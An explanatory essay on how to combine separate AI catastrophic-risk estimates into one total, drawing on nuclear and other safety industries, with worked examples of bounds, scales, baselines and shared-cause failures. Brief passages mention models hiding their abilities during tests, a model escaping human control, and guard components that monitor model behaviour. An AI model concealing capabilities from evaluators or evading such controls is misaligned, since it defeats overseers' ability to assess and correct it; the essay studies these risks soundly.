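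The accident was a loss of coolant, a type that designers had studied closely. But the deterministic test covered only whether the emergency cooling could cope with a leak and one further equipment failure, not what would happen if operators misunderstood their instruments and turned the cooling down. Touzet and colleagues describe a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict and that suited the new probabilistic methods well. Probabilistic analysis became considerably more influential afterwards.

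One accident is good evidence that analysts need to model combinations of failures, but much weaker evidence that they can correctly estimate how often those combinations occur, since a fault tree may include the right events with the wrong probabilities.

Deterministic tests give some protection against wrong estimates. Suppose a plant had no emergency cooling, so that every large pipe break destroyed the core, but analysts believed such a break would happen only once in a million years. Pipe breaks would then add 1 in a million a year to the total, which would give little reason to install emergency cooling. If pipes actually broke once in 1,000 years, the plant's core damage frequency would be at least ten times the benchmark. The American rule requires emergency cooling in either case, so the safety of the core does not depend entirely on an estimate that nobody can check directly.

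### Why surviving every listed accident does not limit the total

The invented plant passes the deterministic test for a power cut, because one generator is enough if the other fails. It would still pass if the outside supply failed once a month instead of once in 20 years. But with 12 power cuts a year, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing core damage, the expected frequency of core damage would be 24 in 10,000 per year, which is 24 times the benchmark for the whole plant.

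Adding more accidents to the list does not solve this. A plant could pass the test for 20 initiating events and still have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year from each, because combinations of failures can be worse than the test assumes. The total would be 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the benchmark, before counting accidents that are not on the list.

Numerical limits for each hazard can be added up to give a ceiling on the total risk, even if that ceiling is too high, as with the hypothetical AI developer's 20 in 10,000. Neither a list of passes nor a set of capability thresholds gives a ceiling, because neither contains probabilities to add.

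### Five industries that use both methods

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found a mixture of the two methods in each.

| Industry | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant survives each design-basis accident | Frequency of core damage, release and public harm |
| Aviation | The aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
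| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known software flaws | Simulations of financial losses |
| Finance | The bank withstands a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession | The chance of losing more than a set amount |
| Submarines | Verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology |

Aviation followed a similar path to nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, it moved from complying with fixed design rules towards searching more broadly for hazards, because compliance had not prevented accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly. The fixed rules still applied to aircraft design.

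Finance relies mainly on probabilities. Banks commonly calculate value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with a given probability. A one-day value-at-risk of $1 million at 95% means a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. It does not measure how large the losses could be on the other 5% of days, so banks may also calculate the average loss on those days. Regulators add stress tests with fixed, severe scenarios.

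The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest of the five. It certifies a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment this way, so the programme does not use one for certification. Engineers use probabilities elsewhere in the field. Touzet and colleagues cite a study of conventional submarines that estimated the likelihood of fires from new lithium-ion batteries to help improve the design.

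They conclude from this comparison that AI developers should also combine the methods. Probabilistic analysis would cover the whole range of risks, and deterministic proofs would rule out the most severe ones. They argue that some harms are so serious that their probability must be zero. In one arrangement they discuss, developers would estimate the harm and its probability, and regulators would compare the estimates with a tolerance set in advance.

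The comparison supports using two methods better than it supports demanding zero probability of failure. A reactor that passes its loss-of-coolant test can still melt down if enough equipment fails, so the nuclear industry's deterministic tests leave some probability of a meltdown. The cybersecurity example is even weaker, because a severity score describes a flaw and doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand an attack. Submarines are an awkward precedent for the probabilistic half of the proposal because their engineers use probabilities to improve designs, while an AI regulator would use them to decide whether a model may be deployed.

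### The missing list of accidents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that researchers who look to nuclear safety for lessons about national AI regulation tend to be quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. One idea they borrow is "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits. Feakins and colleagues are more cautious. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, although they think some techniques will transfer.

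Both nuclear methods start with a list of initiating events, which engineers can compile by going through the plant's design and asking what would happen if each pipe, pump or valve failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical probabilistic assessment assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption is doubtful for AI because a general-purpose model has no comparable set of parts to assess one by one, people use it for countless tasks, and it can gain abilities its developers did not expect.

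Drawing an event tree for one AI scenario is fairly easy, but it is hard to know how many other trees the analysis needs. Touzet and colleagues give an example that begins with the release of a model able to write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

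Researchers have started to look for systematic ways to build the list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework that sorts the features of an AI system into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. Analysts trace paths forward from those features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. This should find more scenarios than an unstructured discussion, but it can't show that none are missing. Ziosi and colleagues consider risk modelling for frontier AI still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields.

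Touzet and colleagues accept that an exhaustive list is very difficult and say developers should set priorities. Fault trees and similar tools can direct limited effort to the scenarios that contribute most to the risk. This is sensible advice about what to study first, but it helps less with the total, because adding up only the most important known scenarios underestimates the risk by an unknown amount. If the invented AI developer's four estimates came to 9 in 10,000, any overlooked and unrelated scenarios with a combined risk much above 1 in 10,000 would take the model over its tolerance of 10 in 10,000.

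Bloomfield and Rushby think the difficulty lies partly in assessing a model without knowing where people will use it. Aviation authorities certify software only as part of a particular aircraft, where it has a defined function. They suggest studying representative applications in detail, as well as worst cases, and leaving much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build those applications. This would make the lists more manageable, but the model's developer would still have to judge the combined risk of all the applications before release, including those nobody has thought of yet.

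### Little failure data

Core damage accidents are too rare for the nuclear industry to measure their frequency directly. According to Balch, the NRC's 2026 proposal builds on almost 4,000 years of reactor operation. At the benchmark rate, that much operation would produce 0.4 accidents on average. The record is therefore too short to confirm the benchmark, just as the launch record was too short to confirm the FAA's limits.

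Probabilistic analysis estimates the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into more common events. Power cuts and generator failures happen often enough to count, and factories can test components. Experts estimate what can't be counted or tested. The total is reliable only if the model connecting these events is sound, but many of the inputs come from experience.

Something similar is possible for AI. Touzet and colleagues report a formula, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Developers can test for the capability, but it is harder to estimate how often people would misuse it, and for the worst harms there is hardly any record of what follows misuse. The proposal therefore uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities.

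Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews with experts, simulations that carry each input's uncertainty through to the result, and Bayesian methods, which revise an estimate as new evidence arrives. In one study they describe, a researcher showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack with the help of such a model. Developers get a number they can use and can see where it came from. But the number is still a judgment, and a total based mostly on judgments can't be much more reliable than the experts who made them.

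AI models also change quickly, while the record of a type of pump can stay useful for many years. Touzet and colleagues therefore propose continually updating the analysis with new tests and incidents. They concede that this may work less well as models improve, because models may routinely hide their abilities during tests or score so highly on every benchmark that the results no longer distinguish them.

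### People who attack on purpose

Unlike a broken pump, an attacker can study the plant and look for better ways to make it fail. If a criminal's first 100 phishing messages fail, the criminal can learn from them and improve the 101st, so a low success rate so far may lead a developer to underestimate the chance of an eventual success. An attacker can also search for the one combination of weaknesses that defeats several safeguards, which equipment failures would produce only by chance.

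The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of the safety goals it drew up for nuclear power in the mid-1980s. *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) quotes the policy's statement that there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for these threats. The NRC handled them through deterministic requirements and expected the risks to stay very low. It wanted analysts to consider the risks from all other initiating mechanisms as fully as current techniques allowed.

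The American safety goals leave out sabotage, the closest nuclear counterpart to the misuse of an AI model. If every domain except loss of control consists of deliberate misuse, a sum modelled on those goals would count only 3 in 10,000 of the invented AI developer's total risk of 13 in 10,000. The model would pass easily with most of its risk uncounted. Nuclear safety is therefore a good precedent for adding up the risks of accidents, but a poor one for including attacks in the same sum.

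To prepare for attackers deterministically, nuclear engineers can define a design-basis threat, a hostile group with stated abilities that the plant's defences must withstand. An AI developer could do the same by assuming, for instance, a skilled team with several months to work and one safeguard already defeated. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough such events for AI. As with a burst pipe, a developer whose defences withstand the chosen group would still not know how often stronger groups attack.

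People in cybersecurity have some experience quantifying attacks, largely because insurers want to express them as expected losses. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations keep their breaches secret and that attackers quickly make old data obsolete. Practical versions of one leading method also assume that the factors are independent and that extreme losses are rare, which can make the total too low.

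### Weak evidence for a pass

A deterministic test of a reactor relies on well-understood physics and on experiments with fuel and cladding, so engineers can calculate what would happen in a pipe break that has never occurred. Developers have no comparable theory of how an AI model will respond to a new request. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the available tests, such as random testing and specialists' attempts to make the model misbehave, provide very low confidence.

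If 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Automated testing makes such large numbers feasible, but the conclusion holds only if real attackers behave like the testers. Some outcomes, such as a model escaping human control, are too dangerous to test directly.

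Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on the model and more on a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour and that engineers can verify thoroughly. Nuclear plant operators do something similar. They don't need to follow every process inside the core, because a few measurements of temperature, pressure, coolant flow and nuclear activity show whether it is within safe limits. An AI guard would need equally informative measurements, but it is easier to recognise an overheated core than to tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

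Touzet and colleagues agree that current AI systems do not allow strong deterministic guarantees. They call for research into AI designs that engineers can prove safe, and into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Proofs would be much stronger evidence than tests, at least for the properties proved.

A proof still needs a precise statement of what counts as safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the harder problem. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that a prominent proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI addresses only three. The missing steps include identifying the hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them. They say no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing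 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. A proven AI system could fail in the same way if its specification left out an important hazard.

Touzet and colleagues think the harms that call for deterministic guarantees are likely to become possible at roughly the level of ability where developers can no longer evaluate models properly. In a reactor, deterministic tests provide some protection when the probabilities are wrong. An AI developer at that level of ability could have unreliable probabilities and, unless the research succeeds in time, no deterministic guarantee.

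## Putting different kinds of harm on one scale

Nuclear engineers can add up the frequencies of thousands of accident sequences because each sequence ends in the same event, damage to the core. The hazards of an AI model lead to different events, such as a theft of money, an outbreak of disease or a model that nobody can shut down. A developer can add these risks only if every team describes its risk in the same terms and measures it in the same unit.

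### What each domain has to supply

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A cyber team's list might include an attack that blacks out a large region, with a chance of 4 in 10,000 a year and 1,000 deaths. No list covers everything, so analysts often add a last entry for all other possibilities, as TU Delft's course text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* explains. Without that entry, a team can lower its reported risk by thinking of fewer scenarios.

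The likelihoods should all cover the same period. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lets assessors choose a time frame, such as one year or five. If the annual chance stays constant, 20 in 10,000 over five years is about 4 in 10,000 a year. A developer who added a five-year figure for biology to a one-year figure for cyber would therefore count the biological risk at about five times its annual level.

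The teams also need the same baseline (the situation they compare the model with) and the same definition of risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only harm to people. Suppose the cyber team subtracts the attacks the model helps to prevent, but the biology team ignores the vaccines it helps to develop. The sum of their figures would then measure neither the model's total harm nor its harm minus its benefits.

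### From a passed test to an upper bound on risk

Finding that a model is below a capability threshold provides none of these things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for cyber offence based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the threshold when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude Mythos Preview in six.

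Opus 4.6 is therefore below the threshold, but that result doesn't specify a number of attackers, a time period or an amount of damage. It also measures ability only loosely, because ten failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5%, which ten attempts can't establish on their own.

A team can still use such a test to put an upper bound on risk if it fills in the rest of the scenario. Suppose the biology team considers small groups without expert training who want to cause an outbreak with at least 1,000 deaths. It argues for three limits:

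- At most 20 such groups a year would make a serious attempt with the model's help.
- At most 1 in 100 would get a workable plan past the safeguards.
- At most 1 in 500 of those with a plan would go on to make the agent, release it and kill that many people.

The expected number of such outbreaks is then at most 20 × 1/100 × 1/500, or 4 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of at least one is no higher. Of these three figures, the capability test supports only the limit of 1 in 100. If the lowest limit experts could defend for the last step were 1 in 50, the same test result would give a bound of 40 in 10,000, which is four times the hypothetical developer's overall tolerance.

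The bound also applies only to the people in the scenario. A model that can't bring a novice up to the necessary level might still save a trained virologist months of work, so the team needs another row for skilled groups, with its own limits. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to reason this way, lowering a scenario's likelihood because the model lacks an ability the scenario requires.

### Three scales for the total

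Once each team has a list of scenarios, the developer can choose how to measure the total risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that risk can be the probability of failure within a given time or the full probability distribution of outcomes. Expected harm is another common option.

The simplest scale is the chance of at least one event at or above a fixed severity, such as 1,000 deaths. The invented model's estimates of 4, 4, 3 and 2 in 10,000 use this scale, and the union bound applies to them directly. The drawback is that an event with 1,000 deaths counts the same as one with a million, and an event with 999 deaths doesn't count.

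The FAA's expected casualties are one form of expected harm, the average damage over many years. Expected harm can also be measured in money, such as the euros per year in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. These averages reflect the size of each harm, and the averages for separate hazards add exactly, but they don't distinguish frequent small harms from rare enormous ones.

A frequency-severity curve keeps them apart. For each number N, it gives the yearly frequency of events with at least N deaths. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* contains the table behind such a curve, a scenario list with an extra column for cumulative probability. Suppose the cyber and biology teams produce these lists:

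| Domain | Scenario | Deaths | Frequency (in 10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hospital computers fail | 10 | 96 |
| Cyber | Long regional blackout | 1,000 | 4 |
| Biology | Poisoning with a toxin | 10 | 16 |
| Biology | Local outbreak | 1,000 | 3 |
| Biology | Pandemic | 1,000,000 | 1 |

To draw the curve, the developer starts with the deadliest scenario and works upwards, adding the frequencies along the way. The two domains can then be added at each number of deaths:

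| Events with at least | Cyber | Biology | Total (in 10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 deaths | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the table, cyber and biology look equally dangerous at the cut-off of 1,000 deaths. Biology is about 200 times worse by expected harm, with about 100 deaths a year compared with about 0.5 for cyber. But cyber causes five times as many fatal events as biology.

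The other two measures can be calculated from the curve. The middle row gives the total for events with at least 1,000 deaths, which is 8 in 10,000. Expected harm is the area under the curve. Adding the curve's height at every whole number of deaths from one to a million gives about 100.8 deaths a year, the same as multiplying each of the five scenarios' deaths by its probability and adding the results. Different curves can have the same area, so expected harm alone isn't enough to reconstruct the curve.

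Two other invented models illustrate the loss. The first causes one accident a year, which kills 10 people, and never causes anything worse. The second has a 20 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 5,000. Both have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. If a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths and the tolerance for one is 10 in 10,000 a year, the first model poses no catastrophic risk, while the second poses twice the tolerated risk.

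A curve is therefore the best of the three when the teams have enough evidence to support one, but the part of the curve that matters most is usually the least certain. In the example, the pandemic accounts for 100 of the 100.8 expected deaths. If its frequency were a tenth of the estimate, the expected total would fall to 10.8, and there isn't enough data on pandemics caused with the help of AI to check which figure is right.

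### Why colours do not add

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these tables mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

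Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tried this on real data about the risk of infection from blood transfusions in Canada. They multiplied each infection's frequency by a severity score and compared the results with the colours in a risk matrix. The infections in the green cells, for low risk, had values from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Three green risks could add up to anywhere from 0.009 to 9. According to the international standard they quote, "risks cannot be aggregated" in a matrix, because no particular number of low risks makes a medium one.

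A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Cox's simplest example has two bands, low and high, for both frequency and severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.065, and a manager who followed the matrix would deal with this smaller risk first.

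Vatanpour and colleagues found the same pattern of rare severe infections and common mild ones, but they had to generate extra data points before the matrix put any risks in the wrong order. They conclude that the practical problem was limited in their case and that organisations shouldn't abandon matrices wholesale. That is reasonable for a first sorting of hazards, but it helps little when adding risks together, because the range within a single colour is wide enough to make the total meaningless. AI hazards probably follow the same awkward pattern, because developers expect the worst outcomes to be the rarest.

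### Compared with what?

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack somewhere in the world would be 20 in 10,000 a year without AI. Existing models raise it to 26, and a new model would raise it to 30. The cyber team could correctly report the risk as 30 (absolute risk), 10 (the increase over a world without AI) or 4 (the increase over existing models, often called marginal risk). If it reports 4 while the biology team reports an absolute figure, the sum is neither the total risk nor the total increase over either baseline.

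Developers' thresholds already use different baselines, as the wording collected by Anterola and colleagues shows. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison. For automated AI research, OpenAI compares progress with its pace in 2024. A developer who turned these thresholds into amounts of risk without adopting a common baseline would have four figures that shouldn't be added together.

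Ratios cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's trials, people helped by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a biological protocol as people without it. That doesn't mean twice as many attacks would succeed, but even if it did, the added risk would depend on the risk without the model. Doubling a risk of 20 in 10,000 adds 20 times as much risk as doubling a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The choice of baseline also affects how much risk builds up over time. If five developers each release a model that adds 4 in 10,000 to the risk from the models before it, none reports more than 4, but together they have added 20. A baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, avoids this problem. But it also makes later models look worse for risks that earlier ones had already created, so a developer may want to publish a figure for each baseline. Only figures with the same baseline should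 be added together.

### A report card that keeps the highest score

Governments, standards bodies and research institutes were trying to combine different AI risks before general-purpose models became the main worry. Of twelve assessment frameworks available by 2024, most gave only high-level advice on reaching an overall judgment. Those with an exact rule took the highest score, averaged the scores, or added some sets of scores and subtracted others. None weighted the risks according to how people would use the system. The scores mostly came from verbal scales, with one point for "little to no impact" and two for "moderate", for example. Averaging such scores treats a moderate impact as twice as bad as a small one, which nobody had established.

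Wisakanto and colleagues start from numbers instead. Their method, which they have built into a spreadsheet, has six severity bands. For deaths, these begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. Its nine likelihood bands run from above 1 in 10 down to practically impossible, mostly in tenfold steps. A lookup table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For instance, a scenario with at least 700 deaths and a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 gets level 4.

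The method then combines the scenarios by taking the maximum. Each row of the report card covers a group of the system's features, such as its reasoning abilities, and shows the highest level that any scenario in that group reached. The headline figure is the highest level on the card. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method uses their highest estimate.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging would not dilute the most serious risks. It does prevent that, but it doesn't show when the total is too high. If a catastrophe in the invented model means 1,000 deaths, its four risks of 4, 4, 3 and 2 in 10,000 each get level 4. The headline is therefore also level 4, the same as for a model with a single risk of 4 in 10,000. The four risks add up to 13 in 10,000, which would get level 5 because it is above the boundary of 10 in 10,000 between the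 two bands. That boundary is also the developer's tolerance.

The spreadsheet also counts the scenarios in each cell. Because the bands have numerical edges, assessors can use these counts to calculate a rough sum, which they couldn't do with colours alone. Four scenarios, each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, add up to between 4 and 40 in 10,000, a range too wide to show whether the total is within a tolerance of 10 in 10,000. The categories also overlap on purpose, to make assessors less likely to miss a hazard, so a sum could count the same harm twice.

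The method still has strengths for aggregation. Assessors must estimate absolute risk over a stated period and write down the scenario and assumptions behind each estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues also sort the scenarios into six kinds of societal damage, including the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of government, to keep detail that a single figure would lose. A developer could keep all of this and replace only the maximum with a sum of narrower estimates.

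### Dollars, casualties and the pace of research

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check across companies. For misuse, they base these thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage per success. They add up the expected harm from each route of attack and count only the harm that AI adds.

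For one route, phishing for login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year and a 20% increase from a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. Ten routes together come to $67.9 billion for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. The total would be $135.8 billion if the developer published the model's weights, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers had access. Teams that assumed different forms of release therefore could not add their results together either.

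Nearly all of these inputs are the authors' illustrative guesses, and they rest on an estimate that cybercrime currently costs $500 billion a year, a figure that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the scale of different harms than for judging a model. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and business email fraud. A successful attack on critical infrastructure costs $3 billion, but with 1.2 extra attempts a year and a 1 in 500 chance of success, these attacks add only about $7 million a year.

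Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They acknowledge that the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while their total is a yearly sum of mostly small losses. Their inputs also allow a comparison based on single incidents. Only two routes have an average loss of at least $1 billion per successful attack, and together they produce about 26 extra successes in 10,000 years. Halving the phishing would remove $9.6 billion of expected harm a year without changing how often those two routes succeed.

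For biological weapons, they measure expected harm in casualties but give no figure, because there are almost no recorded sophisticated attacks from which to estimate the number of attempts or the harm. For automated AI research, they measure the rate of progress instead of harm. Their threshold is five times the earlier trend for at least three months, and they calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

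The choice makes sense for a hazard that has no single route to harm and could make all the others worse. But the three thresholds are in dollars, casualties and multiples of a rate of progress, so they can't be added together. A developer could pass all three without learning anything about the total risk. To include automated research in a sum, the developer would have to estimate how much the acceleration in progress raises the chance of each kind of catastrophe, and then avoid counting that increase again in the other domains.

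### Deaths, rights and trust

Assigning a dollar value to a life would put casualties and financial damage on one scale. Anterola and colleagues mention the value that the US Department of Transportation uses for this purpose, but they keep the two separate because the conversion is open to dispute. Wisakanto and colleagues do convert, equating one death with $10 million of damage in most of their severity bands and, in the lowest band, also with 300 people out of work for a year. The band for 40,000 deaths begins at $40 billion, or $1 million per death, which looks like a misprint for $400 billion. At the printed threshold, a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage would fall one band higher than the usual rate implies.

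Critics argue that some harms have no exchange rate. In their view, a wrongful arrest caused by a model's mistake can't be counted as a small fraction of a death, and money can't measure what a country loses when nobody trusts the news. Philosophers call such harms incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. Adding harms together can also hide serious violations of a few people's rights, much as the expected casualties from a rocket launch can hide a high risk to one person living nearby.

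The usual reply is that developers rank these harms anyway when they decide whether to deploy a model. A developer who releases one model despite a risk to people's rights, but holds back another because of a slightly higher risk of deaths, has judged the second model's combined risks to be worse. Without a stated exchange rate between the harms, the developer still makes that judgment, but it is harder to check whether the next decision is consistent with it.

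This reply is right that developers can't avoid comparing harms, but that isn't enough to justify a common scale. A choice between two packages shows only which one the developer considers worse, while adding harms together requires knowing how much worse. The developer could also refuse any release that violates certain rights, whatever the other harms add up to, without setting an exchange rate between those violations and other harms. The case for adding is therefore stronger only for harms that people already trade against each other, such as deaths, injuries and financial losses.

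A developer that puts deaths and financial damage on one scale should check whether the exchange rate changes the verdict. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. That would equate each death or serious injury with about $20 million, twice the usual $10 million in the severity bands. Suppose a model's expected harm is 5 deaths and $60 million of damage a year, and the developer tolerates the equivalent of 10 deaths. At $10 million per death, the total is 11 and the model fails. At $20 million, the total is 8 and it passes. The developer would then have to justify its exchange rate as carefully as its risk estimates.

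## What changes when the hazards are connected

On a common scale, the four risks of the invented model add up to 13 in 10,000 a year. The chance of a year with at least one catastrophe also depends on whether catastrophes in different domains tend to happen together, so the sum alone isn't enough to calculate it. Connections between hazards can also make the separate estimates too low, which makes the sum too low.

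### Between 4 and 13 bad years

Imagine 10,000 years with the model in use. Cyber offence causes a catastrophe in 4 of them, biological and chemical weapons in 4, loss of control in 3 and manipulation in 2. If no two catastrophes ever share a year, 13 years are bad. If they overlap as much as possible, cyber and biology strike in the same 4 years and the other catastrophes fall within those years, so only 4 are bad. In general, for events with chances p₁ to pₙ:

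largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The upper limit is the union bound. Both limits are sharp, meaning that the separate chances alone are not enough to narrow the range. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) extends the result to the chance of at least two events, at least three, and so on. For the invented model, the chance of two or more catastrophes in one year could be as high as 6.5 in 10,000, if they always came in pairs. The chance of all four could be as high as 2 in 10,000, the smallest of the four risks.

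The overall tolerance of 10 in 10,000 lies within the range of 4 to 13. The chance of a bad year would fall to 10 in 10,000 only if at least 3 of the 13 catastrophes happened in a year that already had one. Independent hazards would coincide far too rarely for that, so a developer who wants a figure well below the sum needs evidence that the hazards overlap a great deal.

### Fewer disasters, but larger ones

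Overlap doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, which stays at 13 per 10,000 years because averages add exactly.

| In 10,000 years | No overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Years with at least one | 13 | 12.994 | 4 |
| Years with all four | 0 | almost 0 | 2 |
| Catastrophes per bad year | 1 | about 1 | 3.25 |

With the most overlap, two years have all four catastrophes, one year has three and one has two. The model would meet a tolerance of 10 in 10,000 for the chance of a bad year, but not for the expected number of catastrophes. A developer has to decide which of the two its tolerance applies to.

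Clustering raises the expected death toll if harm grows faster than the number of events. Suppose one catastrophe in a year kills 1,000 people, but further ones that year are deadlier because hospitals are already full and governments distracted, so that n catastrophes kill 1,000 × n² people. Without overlap, the expected toll over 10,000 years is 13,000 deaths. With the most overlap, it is 2 × 16,000 + 9,000 + 4,000 = 45,000, about three and a half times as many deaths from the same number of catastrophes.

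Harm could also grow more slowly than the number of events, for instance if a second attack mostly hit systems that the first had already disabled. Even if harm grew exactly in proportion, clustering would produce years with 4,000 deaths, and such years would otherwise almost never occur.

A lecture at Gresham College (2026) compares independent risks to dominoes scattered over a table, where one fall might knock over a neighbour or two, and correlated risks to dominoes in a line, where one push brings them all down. According to the lecture, correlation doesn't make the bad event more frequent, but makes it happen to everyone at once. This is true of the first push, but a domino at the end of the line falls more often than it would alone, because its neighbours can knock it over. Similarly, the expected number of catastrophes stays at 13 only if each of the four teams' estimates already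 includes the risk that the other hazards add to its own.

### When several risks have the same cause

A common cause raises several risks at once. If someone stole the model's weights, the thief would have a copy outside the developer's control, which could increase cyber, biology and manipulation risks. A fault in a safeguard shared by every domain would have a similar effect.

Nuclear engineers add a separate term to their fault trees for failures with a shared cause. They often estimate it with the alpha-factor model, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe. The factor αₖ is the share of failure events that disable exactly k components in a group:

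αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events that disabled k components, and m is the size of the group. For failures to start in groups of two electric pumps, α₂ is about 1%.

Even that small share makes losing both pumps much more likely. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 starts, and 1 in 100 failure events stops both pumps while the other 99 stop only one. Those 100 events include 101 pump failures, which would occur over about 50,500 attempts to start the pair. A shared cause therefore stops both pumps about 20 times in a million attempts. If the pumps failed independently at the same rate, both would fail only about once in a million attempts.

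The same kind of term can go into the invented developer's total, and it lowers or raises that total depending on what the teams had already counted. Suppose a faulty update to a classifier that serves both cyber and biology would cause a catastrophe in both domains in 1 year out of 10,000. If both teams included that year in their estimates of 4 in 10,000, the sum counts it twice, and the chance of a bad year is 12 in 10,000 instead of 13. If both teams assumed that the classifier would work, their true risks are 5 in 10,000 each. The chance of a bad year is then 14 in 10,000, and the expected number of catastrophes is 15 per 10,000 years.

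Estimating the term requires a record of failures that shows how many components each failure affected. This data is becoming scarce even in the nuclear industry. American plants had 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become harder as the events become rarer. The factors also vary by component type and cause. For the same pumps, α₂ is about 3.5% among failures with environmental causes, more than three times the overall figure.

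AI developers have no record of catastrophes to count. When their testers find safeguard faults in one domain, they could count how many also affect another. That would give them a factor for faults, but they would still have to judge how often a shared fault leads to two catastrophes.

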